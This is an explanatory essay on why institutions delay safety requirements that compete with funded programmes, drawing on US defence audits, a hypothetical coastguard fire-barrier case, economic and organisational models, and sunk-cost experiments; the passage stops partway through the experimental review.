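# Why institutions postpone safety requirements that compete with funded programmes

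## How a safety requirement is approved, funded and postponed

A safety requirement is a formal demand that a system have a protective feature, pass a test or meet a limit before or during use. Examples include a rule that hospitals must have sprinklers and a crash test that every new car must pass. Governments impose safety requirements on industries, armed forces set them for their own equipment, and some companies, including AI developers, write them for themselves.

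Many safety requirements take effect years after someone first reported the hazard. The responsible body often postpones the start date or the decision, without ever rejecting the requirement, while a funded programme carries on. A funded programme is a project with an approved budget, a schedule and an office responsible for delivering it. A new safety requirement can raise that office's costs, delay its work or stop it from proceeding, which gives it a motive to resist. The office may also have good reasons to wait, since the protective measure may not work or nobody may be able to make it yet. Critics tend to attribute a delay to self-interest, while officials tend to defend it as prudent. Judging between these explanations requires knowing how a requirement moves through an institution and where it can stop.

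### From a reported hazard to a rule in force

In a hypothetical case, a coastguard has ordered forty patrol boats at $10 million each. Eight are in service when a crew reports that a fire in the battery compartment filled the cabin with smoke in under two minutes. Nobody died. If the duty officer logs the fire as a maintenance fault, nobody has to decide anything, so the matter can end there.

Suppose instead that the fleet safety officer states a need: every boat must keep smoke from a battery fire out of the cabin for fifteen minutes. Even drafting such a need and getting it endorsed can take a long time. *Warfighter Support* (2010), a report by the US Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), examined the special procedures American troops in Iraq and Afghanistan used to request equipment urgently. It followed 23 requests through seven phases, from the first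 draft in a fighting unit to the arrival of the first equipment. In the 13 cases with usable records, the regional command endorsed the request between 6 and 446 days after it was drafted. GAO could not establish the causes in each case, but it found that the officers who drafted requests had to learn the procedure on the job, and that reviewers with little more training could send the same need back several times.

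Next the coastguard's requirements board decides whether to validate the requirement, which means accepting that the stated need is real and opens the way to funding. The board can delay validation by asking for a further study. It can also do nothing. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Marine Corps Implementation of the Urgent Universal Needs Process* (2008) describes a request for mine-resistant vehicles that lapsed with no recorded decision. Or the board can validate the need without funding it, which is easy where an institution makes the two decisions separately. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* describes such a separation in the requirements system that the Pentagon created in 2003 and has since replaced. One process validated needs, another acquired the equipment, and a third supplied the funds.

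Once there is money, engineers have to test a design. The board has already validated the need by deciding that smoke in the cabin is a real danger, and the test shows whether this particular barrier stops it. Institutions sometimes identify a real need but choose a product that doesn't meet it. GAO describes how the Pentagon sent an airborne surveillance system called Angel Fire to Iraq to help against roadside bombs. Commanders had asked for surveillance round the clock, but Angel Fire worked only by day. It stayed in use for more than 18 months before they withdrew the request. Skipping or hurrying a test is therefore also risky. For the coastguard, a proper test means taking a boat out of the yard for six weeks and setting fire to its battery compartment. The boat office proposes to do this after the twentieth delivery, by which time half the fleet will have the old design.

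When the rule is finally due to take effect, the coastguard can defer the start date by a year. It can also grant a waiver, which exempts a particular programme from a requirement, for all boats already under contract. If the contract covers all forty boats, the rule is then in force but applies to none of them. Deadlines can also slip without a formal decision. A Pentagon memorandum of 2004 defined the most urgent requests as those needing an answer within 120 days. Officials at the Joint Rapid Acquisition Cell, the office meant to speed up requests concerning more than one armed service, told GAO that they had found this deadline too hard to meet. In practice they worked to a range of 120 days to two years, and no guidance recorded the change.

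### Why a late requirement takes from a funded programme

The fire barrier costs $500,000 a boat, or $20 million for the fleet, which is the price of two boats. The coastguard doesn't have $20 million to spare, because it drew up this year's budget before the fire.

Real budgets work in much the same way. The Pentagon starts on a budget about two years before Congress approves the funding, according to Breaking Defense, a trade publication, and a commission on budget reform complained that this left the department slow to respond to unexpected events. If a hazard comes to light in the meantime, the money is already assigned. The organisation can then wait for the next budget, ask the legislature for extra funds, or take money from something it has already agreed to fund.

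Moving money already approved for one purpose to another is called reprogramming. In *DOD Transfer and Reprogramming Authorities*, McGarry (2020) distinguishes a transfer between appropriation accounts from a reprogramming within a single account, but the looser sense covers both. According to the Congressional Research Service (2024), Congress routinely allows the Pentagon to move a limited amount to meet unforeseen costs. At the time of GAO's audit, the department could start a new purchase this way without asking Congress if it would cost less than $20 million over its first three years. The limit for a new research project was $10 million. The Department of Defense Inspector General says that money for urgent Marine Corps requests typically comes from reprogramming approved programmes' funds and from supplementary money from Congress.

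So the money usually already belonged to someone who was reluctant to give it up. Getting funds caused the main delay for 11 of the 23 urgent requests that GAO followed. GAO did not choose the 23 at random, so the share can't be generalised to all urgent requests. One request, for mobile equipment to scan for explosives, took 509 days to fill, and the Army spent 293 of them reprogramming the money. Another, for communications equipment in Afghanistan, took 474 days, including 131 in which officials could not agree which service would pay. No service ever refused to sponsor a joint request, according to the Joint Rapid Acquisition Cell, but some let requests wait up to two years for the next budget.

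Congress had foreseen part of this problem in a 2004 law, which let the Secretary of Defense draw on any available defence funds, up to $100 million a year, for equipment urgently needed to stop combat deaths. GAO found that this power was used four times in five years. The Secretary's office waited for requests, and officials at the acquisition cell said that the services rarely made them because the funding and plans of existing programmes "could be disrupted". Service officials also told GAO that they did not like to spend their own money on a joint need without an assurance that the next budget would replace it.

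Safety requirements compete less with funded programmes when they have a separate source of money. Between 2005 and 2008, a wartime account called the Iraq Freedom Fund supplied about $443 million for joint urgent needs and helped to pay for 31 of roughly 102 approved requests that did not concern roadside bombs. By 2009 it supplied nothing for joint urgent needs. Reprogramming also sometimes succeeds. At the end of the 2009 budget year, the Pentagon moved $624 million, with Congress's approval, to buy protective equipment for troops in Afghanistan.

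A funded programme may also have defenders outside the organisation that runs it. Emelie Rutherford reported in *Defense Daily* that Congress turned down about half of a $1.2 billion request to move money to surveillance equipment for troops in the field. The defence committees objected to taking it from programmes that included Army Humvees and the Navy's version of the F-35 fighter. They had reason to object, because legislators approve money for stated purposes and would lose much of their control if a department could move it freely.

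Time and approval can be as scarce as money. Even a free barrier would need six weeks in the yard and time from engineers who have boats to finish. If the coastguard's next payment depends on a review of the boats, the office gains little from a test that might fail shortly before that review.

### Six reasons for delay

The boat office could have any of six reasons for wanting the fire barrier to wait.

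- Rivalry for money: the barrier costs as much as two boats, and the office would rather have the boats.
- Threat to schedule: the work would hold up deliveries that the office has promised.
- Fear of what a test would show: a bad result would cast doubt on the eight boats already at sea, and the coastguard might have to withdraw them.
- Doubt that the measure works: some engineers think the barrier will trap heat and make the fire worse.
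- Lack of means to comply: no agreed standard exists for measuring smoke in a cabin, or only one factory makes the material, or the yard has no staff trained to fit it.
- Unclear responsibility: the boat office thinks the battery maker should act, the battery maker points to the yard, and nobody has authority to settle it.

Unclear responsibility and rivalry for money easily combine. In the communications case, the 131 days look like a result of unclear responsibility, since no service had been told that the job was its own. Rivalry for money was also present, because the services had to settle who would pay.

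Doubt about the measure, lack of resources and unclear responsibility can each be a sound reason for delay. GAO describes a request for a vehicle-mounted detector of buried bombs that took 435 days to reach troops because the system was still experimental and its makers had to develop it. The Army received about 10 urgent requests a year before September 2001 and about 290 a month in 2009, but had no more headquarters staff to handle them. In a later audit, GAO found that the Pentagon had no senior official to lead its work on urgent needs it had already validated. When a measure is costly and hard to undo, there can also be value in waiting to learn more, which economists call the option value of waiting.

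The same three reasons make good pretexts, because outsiders find them hard to check. An outsider can, however, look at what the organisation did about the obstacle. If the boat office doubts the barrier, it can pay for a burn test, and if there is no standard, it can commission one. If it cites doubt year after year but declines to buy the test that would settle the matter, that suggests a pretext but does not prove one. The test may be dangerous, the office may lack the authority to order it, or people may have neglected the problem. In 2005 the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff issued an instruction that created a board to decide how to fund joint requests, but the board had never met by the time of GAO's audit. GAO does not explain why, and the cause could be either inattention or a deliberate choice.

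A sincere reason for postponing a requirement can still be used as a pretext. An engineer may honestly doubt the barrier, and her manager may use that doubt to protect the budget. The doubt is then a sound reason for the engineer's decision but a pretext for the manager's.

### Three grades of evidence for a motive

Claims about why an institution delayed vary greatly in the strength of their evidence. They fall into three grades: motives stated in a document from the time, motives alleged by a participant, and motives inferred by an analyst.

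The strongest evidence of why a requirement was postponed is a document written at the time. If the minutes of the coastguard's board record that members put off the burn test to protect the delivery date, there is little doubt about the reason. But such a document is strong evidence only of the motives of the people who wrote it. In December 2007 the deputy commander of US Central Command wrote in a memorandum that 38 joint requests from the previous budget year were still unresolved because of funding shortages. He was writing during the delay and was in a position to know that the money had not come. But he was also asking for more funds, and the memorandum is not evidence of what the services that held the money were thinking. People also write with later readers in mind, so they may record a respectable reason in the minutes and leave out the one that mattered.

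A participant's allegation comes next. Participants know things that were never written down, but they may misremember, and they often have blame to shift. When service officials said they were reluctant to spend their own funds, they were admitting something unflattering about themselves. Their account therefore deserves more trust than that of the acquisition cell staff, who were describing rivals when they told GAO that the services were guarding their programmes.

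Without a written reason or a witness, an analyst has to infer motive from the order of events, the budget and the incentives. The boat office learned in March that the barrier would cost two boats, and in April it asked for another study. Competition for money would explain the timing, but so would a real gap in the first study. The inference is stronger when many cases show the same pattern and other explanations fail in most of them. Even then, it may establish a cause but not a motive. GAO's auditors judged that funding was the main cause of delay in 11 cases, but a service can lack money for a request without wanting it to fail.

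### What a long interval can show

The length of a delay is weak proof that it was improper, although it is the proof most often offered, because ordinary business in large institutions is slow. The Acquisition Innovation Research Center (2024), which studies how the Pentagon buys equipment, reports that the review of one requirements document took 336 days on average across a sample of 20 Navy programmes. GAO put the average time to validate a need through the normal system at up to 10 months, and found that the normal acquisition process took two years or more to deliver. The urgent requests did fairly well by that standard, since all but one of the 23 led to some equipment reaching the field within two years of endorsement.

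Approval can move faster than its normal pace. The research centre estimated that a streamlined procedure at US Special Operations Command could cut review and approval times by more than half. If an institution is needlessly slow with everything, its safety requirements will be delayed too, even though nobody wants to delay them.

The recorded length of a delay may be wrong. The Pentagon's database of joint requests recorded when someone entered each milestone, not when the request reached it. Army policy was to close a request 120 days after the planned delivery if no one had reported whether the equipment arrived. The length also depends on the starting date. A critic may count from the first fire and an official from the day the board received a complete statement of need, and their totals can differ by more than a year even if both report accurately.

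The time taken to approve a safety requirement is more informative when compared with the time taken for other decisions. If the coastguard takes three years after the fire to issue a rule, that could be its usual speed. But if the same board approved new cabin heaters for the same boats in four months, and the heaters needed no money from the boat programme, the three years would need explaining. It also helps to check what happened during those years. If engineers spent them building and burning prototypes, the coastguard was working on the problem. If nobody worked on the file for thirty months, until the last boat was delivered, competition for money and the threat to the schedule are the first explanations to investigate.

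## Models of why organisations wait

If nobody works on a fire barrier until the yard delivers the last boat, an analyst may suspect that the boat office was protecting its schedule. That suspicion rests on a model, a simplified account of what people would do if they faced certain rewards and limits. Economists, political scientists and safety researchers have built several models that bear on safety requirements. An analyst can use one to work out what other evidence to expect if a given reason was at work, but not to establish why a particular coastguard delayed. In most of these models, an organisation can postpone a safety requirement even when nobody is lazy or dishonest.

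### Work that nobody measures

Suppose the coastguard pays the head of the boat office a bonus for each boat that arrives on time. It also wants her to look for fire hazards, but has no good way to tell how well she does so. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) analysed this kind of problem in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, using a model in which an employer sets the pay and an employee divides her attention among several tasks. The more attention she gives to one task, the harder an extra hour on any other becomes. She therefore puts extra effort wherever it earns the most, and a bonus for deliveries alone draws her away from looking for hazards.

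Older models, which had a single task, could not easily explain why so many employers pay a fixed salary even when they have a good measure of output. In those models the main drawback of a bonus was that it exposed the employee to luck. A second task adds another drawback, the work she neglects. Holmstrom and Milgrom consider pay that consists of a salary plus a rate, *a*, for each unit of measured output on task 1, when nobody can measure task 2 at all. If the employee does some of both, the best rate is:

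*a* = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ and B₂ are the employer's gains from a little more effort on deliveries and on hazards. C₁₁ and C₂₂ show how fast each task grows more burdensome as the employee does more of it, and C₁₂ shows how much extra work on one task makes the other more burdensome. Her dislike of risk is r, and σ² is the size of the random error in the measure of deliveries. The denominator accounts for luck, since a noisier measure calls for a smaller bonus. The numerator accounts for neglected hazard work. When the tasks compete for her attention, C₁₂ is positive, and the employer has to subtract the value of the hazard work that the bonus drives out. If that value is large enough, the best bonus is zero or negative, even if deliveries are valuable and the coastguard can count them perfectly.

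In this model, a fixed salary gets work done because people will do some work without a bonus and will divide it among tasks as the employer asks. Holmstrom and Milgrom use this to explain why home remodelling contracts seldom reward punctual completion, although delays are common. A homeowner can check the completion date but not the builder's care, so a deadline bonus would encourage the builder to work faster but less carefully. Commercial buyers can specify and monitor quality more easily, and their contracts commonly include deadline clauses. Holmstrom and Milgrom also mention a rival explanation, that homeowners often change the design partway through, which would cancel any deadline.

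The model implies that neglect of safety requirements should be worst where an institution can count deliveries easily and rewards them heavily. Neglect should ease if the institution cuts the delivery bonus or gives the safety work to someone else. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that an employer should put the easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another, with a single person responsible for each task. A coastguard that followed this advice would have a safety office with fixed salaries and no delivery targets. But the safety office would still need a boat for six weeks, and the boat office would still have a reason to refuse. The model leaves out this conflict because its tasks compete only for attention.

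Holmstrom and Milgrom's evidence concerns pay. Fast-food franchisees, for example, keep at least 90% of their sales, while managers of nearly identical company-owned restaurants typically receive no explicit reward for sales or profit. This fits the theory but provides little evidence about safety. The employer in the model also values the neglected task and sets pay accordingly. The model can therefore explain why a well-meaning coastguard gets too little safety work from its boat office, but not why the coastguard's own leaders would postpone a safety rule.

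Leaders may put off preventive work because they misread the results of their own pressure. Repenning and Sterman (2001), in *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*, reached this view after more than a dozen case studies of companies trying to improve their operations. In their model, output depends on hours worked and on capability, which is how much each hour yields. Maintenance and training build capability after a delay, and capability declines without them.

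A manager who is behind target can have people skip maintenance and spend those hours on production. Capability hardly changes at first, so output rises. Months later the machines start to break down, output falls, and the manager needs even more production hours to catch up. Repenning and Sterman call this the capability trap. Escaping it is unattractive because restoring maintenance lowers output before raising it.

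Managers often misread the early gain. In an example from the paper, a manager needs six more productive hours a week from each worker and applies production pressure (output, cost and schedule goals that compete with safety work and other prevention). Each worker finds two hours by cutting breaks and four by cutting training and improvement work. The manager sees only the rise in output, so he concludes that each worker had been slacking for six hours a week, when the true figure was two. When breakdowns follow, he blames the staff again. The company also promotes people who rescue troubled projects, and these people tend to favor others like themselves.

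This model can explain delays that cost and technical doubt can't. At BP's refinery in Lima, Ohio, a team took two weeks and $5,000 to stop the wasteful burning of butane, which saved $1.5 million a year. Some of the workers had known about the waste for eight years and already knew how to stop it. Repenning and Sterman attribute the delay to a belief that nobody had the time or resources for improvement.

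They also report companies' attempts to escape the trap. The chemical company Du Pont spent 10–30% more on maintenance, relative to the value of its plants, than the industry's leaders, yet its plants ran less of the time. A team there built a game in which players saw performance fall before it recovered. Plants that took up the programme cut direct maintenance costs by an average of 20%, while costs rose by 7% at 23 comparable plants that did not. At Lima, maintenance costs rose by 30% in the first six months, but managers had seen this in the game and persisted. Safety incidents and lost hours later fell to a quarter of their earlier level.

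These results are encouraging, but the plants that joined may have been readier to change than the others. The workers who stayed at Lima also had an unusual motive, since BP had announced that it would close the refinery. Good maintenance eventually saves money for the company that does it, so managers there mainly needed patience. A smoke barrier may never save the coastguard what it spent, because much of the harm it prevents would fall on crews and their families, so even a very patient boat office might decline to buy one.

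### Why a begun programme keeps its money

A programme is hardest to stop once it has spent most of its budget. *Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies* (Dewatripont and Maskin, 1995) showed that even a funder who ignores past spending may keep paying for a bad project. The explanation people often give is reluctance to write off past spending, which psychologists have studied in experiments.

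In their model, a bank lends to projects without knowing which are good. A good project finishes in one period and a poor one takes two. Suppose a poor project costs $100 million in each of two years and returns $150 million at the end. No bank would knowingly start it, since it loses $50 million overall. But after a year the first $100 million is already spent. The bank would lose $100 million by stopping and $50 million by finishing, so it finishes. The project's manager gains reputation and perks if the project is completed, and loses if it stops halfway. She knows from the start that the project is poor and that the bank will not stop it, so she applies for the loan.

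The bank could deter her by promising to stop poor projects, but it would have no reason to keep the promise. Dewatripont and Maskin's solution is to require a separate lender to supply the second year's funds. The second lender can't observe how well the first one supervised the project, and it wants a share of the proceeds. The first lender therefore gains less from supervising and does less of it. In the example, the expected return might fall from $150 million to $90 million. Nobody would then pay $100 million to finish, so the promise to stop becomes believable and managers with poor projects stay away. The arrangement changes the outcome only when finishing is worth more than its remaining cost with one lender and less than that cost with two. Good projects that take a long time also lose their funding.

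This model does not include safety requirements, but they often depend on the same kind of threat. Before the coastguard signs the contract, it can credibly threaten to buy no boats without a fire barrier. Once thirty boats are afloat and the rest are nearly finished, stopping would hurt the coastguard more than carrying on. The boat office can foresee this, leave the barrier out, and expect a waiver. If this is common, we would expect institutions to waive requirements more often late in a programme than early, and less often where an independent body must release the money in stages.

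The model explains why the programme survives but not why the barrier has to wait, a limit that critics of large programmes can overlook. If finishing the boats is worth $200 million more than it costs, the coastguard can add a $20 million barrier and still come out $180 million ahead. The programme may also survive for other reasons. Dewatripont and Maskin accept that governments also rescue failing enterprises to avoid unemployment, and Maskin (1996) suggests ideology as another possible reason, since socialist governments were committed in principle to full employment. A legislator with a shipyard in her district might defend the boats whatever it cost to finish them.

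An agency may also defend a programme because it sees the programme as its proper work. In *Bureaucratic Politics and Foreign Policy* (Brookings), the political scientist Morton Halperin argued that departments and the people in them have interests to protect and promote, and that what looks like a deliberate national decision may be a shaky compromise between rivals. He used the word "essence" for the dominant group's view of what an agency's missions and capabilities should be. A coastguard that prides itself on rescues will regard patrol boats as essential and battery compartments as a low priority. On Halperin's account, a requirement should wait longest when it takes money from the core mission and benefits something the agency cares less about, and one of the same cost should move faster if it strengthens the core mission.

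James Q. Wilson's *Bureaucracy* (1989) puts more weight on independence. *Bureaucratic Breakdown* (2012), in The Regulatory Review, summarises his division of an agency into operators, who do the front-line work, managers, who absorb political shocks, and executives, who protect the agency's turf and autonomy. Problems can go unaddressed because these groups have different roles and incentives. The boat crew might treat smoke as part of the job, their manager might want to avoid trouble, and the head of the coastguard might be busy keeping another ministry out of the agency's affairs. Nobody might then act on the report of the fire, even though nobody had decided to suppress it.

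Rivalry over money and concern for autonomy can look alike, but an offer of outside funds should help to distinguish them. An office that is short of money will accept a barrier if someone else pays, whereas one guarding its independence may refuse even a free barrier if it comes with inspectors from another agency.

The evidence for these accounts is mostly descriptive. *Getting Down to Details*, Reason's review of Wilson's book, quotes Wilson calling the book "primarily descriptive". Its examples include the FBI's reluctance to take part in the drug war and the poor environmental record of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company. Both fit the idea that agencies neglect work outside their core mission, though a collection of cases can't show how often this happens. But in another of Wilson's examples, the Federal Trade Commission's behaviour depended heavily on who chaired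 it. Critics of the bureaucratic approach likewise argue that it understates the power of presidents and other leaders, and that it lets senior officials escape responsibility for decisions they could have changed. Rivalry between offices is a poor explanation for the missing fire barrier if a minister could have ordered it and chose not to.

### Drift without a decision

In Jens Rasmussen's model, safety can decline without anyone deciding to reduce it. Rasmussen, an engineer who spent decades studying industrial risk, described in *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997) how people at work adapt within three boundaries. Beyond the first, the organisation fails economically. Beyond the second, the workload becomes unacceptable. Beyond the third, the boundary of functionally acceptable performance, an accident may happen. Workers constantly vary how they work in small ways. Management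 encourages the variations that save money, and workers prefer the ones that save effort. Both pressures push practice towards the third boundary.

Hazardous systems usually have several layers of protection, so people have trouble seeing how close they are to an accident. If a crew skips one check, the other layers still hold and nothing happens. Whether skipping it was safe depends on what people elsewhere have skipped. Rasmussen illustrates this with the ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987. His diagram of the accident includes overloaded trucks, excess passengers, berth design, time pressure from operations managers and the crew's working patterns. The decision-makers were each trying to run their part of the business efficiently, and none of them could see the whole. The sociologist Diane Vaughan describes a related process, the "normalisation of deviance", in which a group comes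 to accept departures from its own standards as normal.

If drift explains a delay, the records should show many short postponements, each with a local reason, but no decision to abandon the requirement. The coastguard might put off the burn test for a month because of a storm, then for another because of a rescue. Protection should also weaken fastest where cost pressure is strong and several other safeguards still seem to be working. Rasmussen thought that safety campaigns could counter drift, but only while an organisation kept them going. He also warned that people might use up an extra margin of safety by adapting their behaviour to it. He preferred to make the boundary visible and let people practise working near it.

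A test is one way to show where the boundary is. If the coastguard knew how long the cabins of its current boats stayed clear of smoke, crews and managers could judge how much protection they were giving up.

Drift is easy to find after an accident, which weakens it as an explanation. Rasmussen observes that workers practically never follow written rules to the letter, so an investigator can always find someone who broke one. He bases his claim of systematic migration on court reports from disasters such as Bhopal, Flixborough, Zeebrugge and Chernobyl. Plants that took the same shortcuts and had no accident produced no such reports. His diagram also has no scale, so an investigator can't use it to measure how far or how fast a plant has moved. Wahlström and Rollenhagen (2014) accept the idea of managing safety as a control problem, but argue that to use it efficiently, analysts must identify,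 at least roughly, the people, technology, organisation and information involved.

Some delays in rule-making can be explained without cost pressure. Rasmussen reports that American regulators typically needed six to ten years to develop adequate detailed rules, and technology could change a lot in that time. One response was a general legal duty on employers to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards likely to cause death or serious harm, which left companies to work out the details.

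### When waiting is the better choice

Delay can also be the right decision. For example, a measure might cost an unrecoverable $100 million and have a 50% chance of working. If it works, it prevents harm worth *h* million dollars a year for five years. A one-year, $5 million test would establish whether it works. For simplicity, harm in later years counts as much as harm now.

An agency that acts at once has an even chance of preventing five years of harm, and pays $100 million in any case. Its expected gain, in millions of dollars, is:

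½ × 5*h* − 100 = 2.5*h* − 100

An agency that tests first pays $5 million and gives up a year of protection. It then buys the measure only if the test shows that it works, which leaves four years of benefit:

½ × (4*h* − 100) − 5 = 2*h* − 55

Testing first saves $50 million on average, because half the time it prevents the agency from buying something useless. The test costs $5 million, so the net saving is $45 million. But the agency loses a year of protection, worth half of *h* on average. Testing first is therefore better when *h* is below $90 million, and acting at once is better when it is above.

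If the harm is $60 million a year, testing first yields $65 million and acting now yields $50 million. A year's delay is then justified, even though people will suffer harm during that year that the measure might have prevented. The extra $15 million is the option value of waiting, and it comes entirely from what the agency learns. If the agency waited a year without testing and then bought the measure, it would gain only $20 million, less than if it had acted immediately.

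Now suppose that the agency counts only a third of the harm, perhaps because the rest falls on crews, families or another ministry's budget, or because nobody will reward it for preventing a fire. It would value preventing $60 million of harm a year at $20 million. Even after a successful test, the remaining four years of protection would be worth $80 million to the agency, less than the measure's $100 million cost, so it would not buy the measure. Since no test result could change that decision, the agency would not spend $5 million on the test.

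The same agency has nothing to gain from validating the requirement. Even if the measure were certain to work and the agency bought it immediately, five years of protection would be worth $100 million to it, exactly the price. It can therefore refuse to accept that the need is real for the same reason it refuses the test. Its reasoning differs from that of an agency that waits for good reasons only in how much of the harm it counts.

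| Harm prevented each year if the measure works | Best choice when all the harm counts | Choice of an agency that counts a third |
|---|---|---|
| Below $27.5 million | Do nothing | Do nothing |
| $27.5–82.5 million | Test first | Do nothing |
| $82.5–90 million | Test first | Test first |
| $90–270 million | Act now | Test first |
| Above $270 million | Act now | Act now |

When the annual harm is between $27.5 million and $82.5 million, the agency refuses a test that society should want. Between $90 million and $270 million, it makes the less obvious mistake of ordering a test when it should act. If the harm is $120 million a year, acting now yields $200 million and testing first yields $185 million, but the agency prefers the test because it counts only $40 million of that harm. It will carry out the test in good faith and buy the measure if it works, and will probably look prudent to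 outsiders. Paying for a test is therefore good evidence that an agency wants to know the answer, but it doesn't prove that the agency gives the harm its full weight.

### What would separate prudence from refusal

Both agencies can truthfully say that nobody yet knows whether the measure works. An investigator can learn more from what they do about that doubt, as with the coastguard's burn test. At $60 million a year, the agency that counts all the harm pays for the test and acts on the result, while the agency that counts only a third of it does neither.

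Doubt about whether a measure will work is a weak reason to refuse a cheap test. With harm of $60 million a year, a successful measure is worth $140 million after its cost, even with only four years left. A $5 million test is therefore worth paying for unless the chance of success is below about 3.6%, so an agency that gives the measure a one in ten chance should still run the test.

The agency may have better reasons to refuse, such as a sincere belief that the harm is below $27.5 million a year, or knowing that someone else is already running the test. The test may not settle the question, for example if a laboratory fire behaves differently from a fire at sea. It may also cost far more than critics suppose, particularly if it takes a boat out of service. But in this example, if the test cost more than $20 million, the agency should skip it and buy the measure rather than do nothing. An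 investigator should therefore look for the agency's own estimates of the harm, the chance of success and the price of the test, preferably in papers from the time. If the agency accepted the figures in the example and still refused, it can't defend the refusal as prudent waiting.

Offering an agency money can help show why it is waiting. If an outside fund paid half the price of the measure, the agency that counts a third of the harm would pay $50 million for protection that it values at $80 million after a successful test. It would then gain $10 million on average by testing first. An agency that still refused would need another reason, such as fear of missing a delivery date. Offering a free test helps distinguish the reasons further. An agency that only places a low value on the harm has no use for the result, but it has no reason to prevent the test. An agency that blocks a free test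 that would not delay its programme may be afraid of what the test would show or unwilling to let outsiders in.

The example oversimplifies by treating the agency as a single decision-maker. Halperin and Wilson argue that agencies consist of people with conflicting aims, so the engineers may want the test while the finance office blocks it. The example also assumes that the agency knows the harm and the chance of success, when a real agency may have evidence from only one fire. The one-third share is an assumption too, and a critic could explain almost any delay by choosing a low enough share after the event.

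To avoid this, the critic has to estimate the share from the agency's other decisions. Suppose the coastguard recently spent $30 million on life rafts that it expected to prevent $40 million of harm. If it bought them only to prevent that harm, it counts at least three-quarters of the harm to its crews. At that share, testing the measure in the example would be worth $35 million to it, and indifference to harm could not explain a refusal.

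## Experiments on sunk costs and near misses

The bank in Dewatripont and Maskin's model ignores what it has already spent, but real officials may not. Psychologists have tested this with two kinds of experiment. One concerns the sunk-cost effect, a tendency to continue with something because of money, time or effort that cannot be recovered. The other concerns escalation of commitment, in which people put more into a course of action after learning that it is going badly.

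Other experiments study near misses, events that could have ended in disaster but by luck did not. The coastguard's battery fire was a near miss because smoke filled the cabin but nobody died. The boat office might postpone the fire barrier because it has already spent so much on the old design, or because it sees the crew's survival as a sign that the design is safe.

In all these experiments, researchers give similar groups of people slightly different versions of the same situation and compare their choices. This lets them isolate a cause, which they can rarely do with archives, but the situation is usually imaginary.

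### Money already spent

In *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (1985), Arkes and Blumer reported ten experiments, most of them questionnaires for American college students. In one, students imagined running an airline company that was spending $10 million to develop a plane invisible to radar. When the work was 90% complete, a rival began selling a faster and far more economical plane of the same kind. Of 48 students, 41 (85%) chose to spend the last 10% of the money. Another 60 students read that the company had spent nothing on such a plane, and that an employee had suggested using its last $1 million of research funds to develop one. Ten (17%) agreed.

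Past spending may not explain all of that gap. The first group could get a $10 million plane by spending another $1 million, while the second would get only a $1 million plane. Arkes and Blumer saw this problem and asked 60 more students about spending $10 million on a new plane. Again 10 agreed, but this group would have had to spend ten times as much as the first. Some of the 41 may have agreed simply because the last step was cheap, and nobody tested this by asking students with no past investment whether they would pay $1 million to complete a $10 million plane that was nearly ready.

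Students with a past investment were also more optimistic. On a scale from 0 to 100, they put the plane's chance of financial success at 41 on average, against 34 among students who had not started. Arkes and Blumer could not tell whether the optimism led to the spending or followed from it. The difference is modest, but an office deep into a programme may sincerely overrate its prospects, which matters to anyone who relies on an agency's own estimates from the time of a delay.

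Their experiment on a printing company is closer to the coastguard's problem. A bankrupt competitor offers the company a superior press for $10,000. When the company had recently spent $200,000 on delivery trucks, 49 of 64 students would buy the press. When it had spent the $200,000 on a press instead, only 43 of 81 would, although the offer would have improved on its existing equipment by as much. Some who refused wrote that they already had a good, new press. Arkes and Blumer concluded that people dislike appearing wasteful. Tearing out new battery compartments to fit a fire barrier would look wasteful in the same way, even if it was the right thing to do.

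The one experiment with real purchases gave a weaker result. Arkes and Blumer had a university theatre sell season tickets, in random order, at the full price of $15 or at a discount of $2 or $7. Over the first five plays, the 18 people who had paid full price used 4.11 tickets on average, compared with 3.32 and 3.29 in the two discount groups. This difference only just passed a lenient statistical test, and the larger discount had no more effect than the smaller one. There was no significant difference over the last five plays.

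Another experiment was poor evidence for the effect. Students imagined having bought a $100 ski trip and a $50 ski trip for the same weekend, and expecting to enjoy the $50 trip more. Of 61 students, 33 still chose the $100 trip. But when other students imagined winning a free choice between the two trips, 44 of 86 also chose the $100 one. They had spent nothing, so they may have taken the price as a sign of quality. Arkes and Blumer also gave the original question to 181 more students to test whether training in economics reduced the effect. Only 61 chose the $100 trip, and the training made no detectable difference.

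### Responsibility for a failing investment

Staw (1976), in *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, asked whether people cling to a failing investment because they chose it themselves. He had 240 business students play a company executive. Some first chose which of two divisions would receive an extra $10 million for research and development, while others were given a choice already made. All of them then learned whether the chosen division had done well or badly, and divided another $20 million between the two.

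Among the 119 students who had made the first choice, those who received bad news put about $13 million, or 64.8% of the new money, into the same division. Those who received good news put in about $9.2 million, or 46.0%. The difference was smaller among students who had inherited the choice. Staw's finding suggests that a boat programme is least likely to be cancelled when it is in trouble and the people who started it still control the budget.

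Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek (1993), in *Escalation Bias*, obtained Staw's materials and repeated the exercise with spending on advertising and product design. Every participant made the first choice themselves, because Staw had found the strongest effect among people who had done so. The experiments also varied whether the results covered five years or five quarters, in case participants thought it was too early to judge.

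| Experiment | People | Share reinvested after bad results | Share reinvested after good results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staw: research and development | 119 | 64.8% | 46.0% |
| Armstrong and colleagues: advertising, five years, MBA students | 79 | 57.8% | 58.8% |
| Advertising, five years, undergraduates | 26 | 55.5% | 64.8% |
| Advertising, five quarters, undergraduates | 28 | 64.3% | 53.6% |
| Advertising, five years, New Zealand undergraduates | 56 | 49.8% | 50.4% |
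| Advertising, five quarters, New Zealand undergraduates | 49 | 58.1% | 54.2% |
| Product design, five years, New Zealand undergraduates | 59 | 45.8% | 48.5% |
| Product design, five quarters, New Zealand undergraduates | 68 | 47.5% | 56.3% |

In five of the seven new comparisons, people put slightly less into the division after bad news than after good. The simple averages were 54.1% after bad news and 55.2% after good. Several groups were small, so the comparisons could have missed a modest effect, but an effect as large as Staw's should have appeared in at least one of them. Armstrong and colleagues also describe an earlier replication by Singer and Singer, which tested only people who had made the first choice themselves and then received bad news. Its 96 participants put in 46%, compared with 64.8% in Staw's study.

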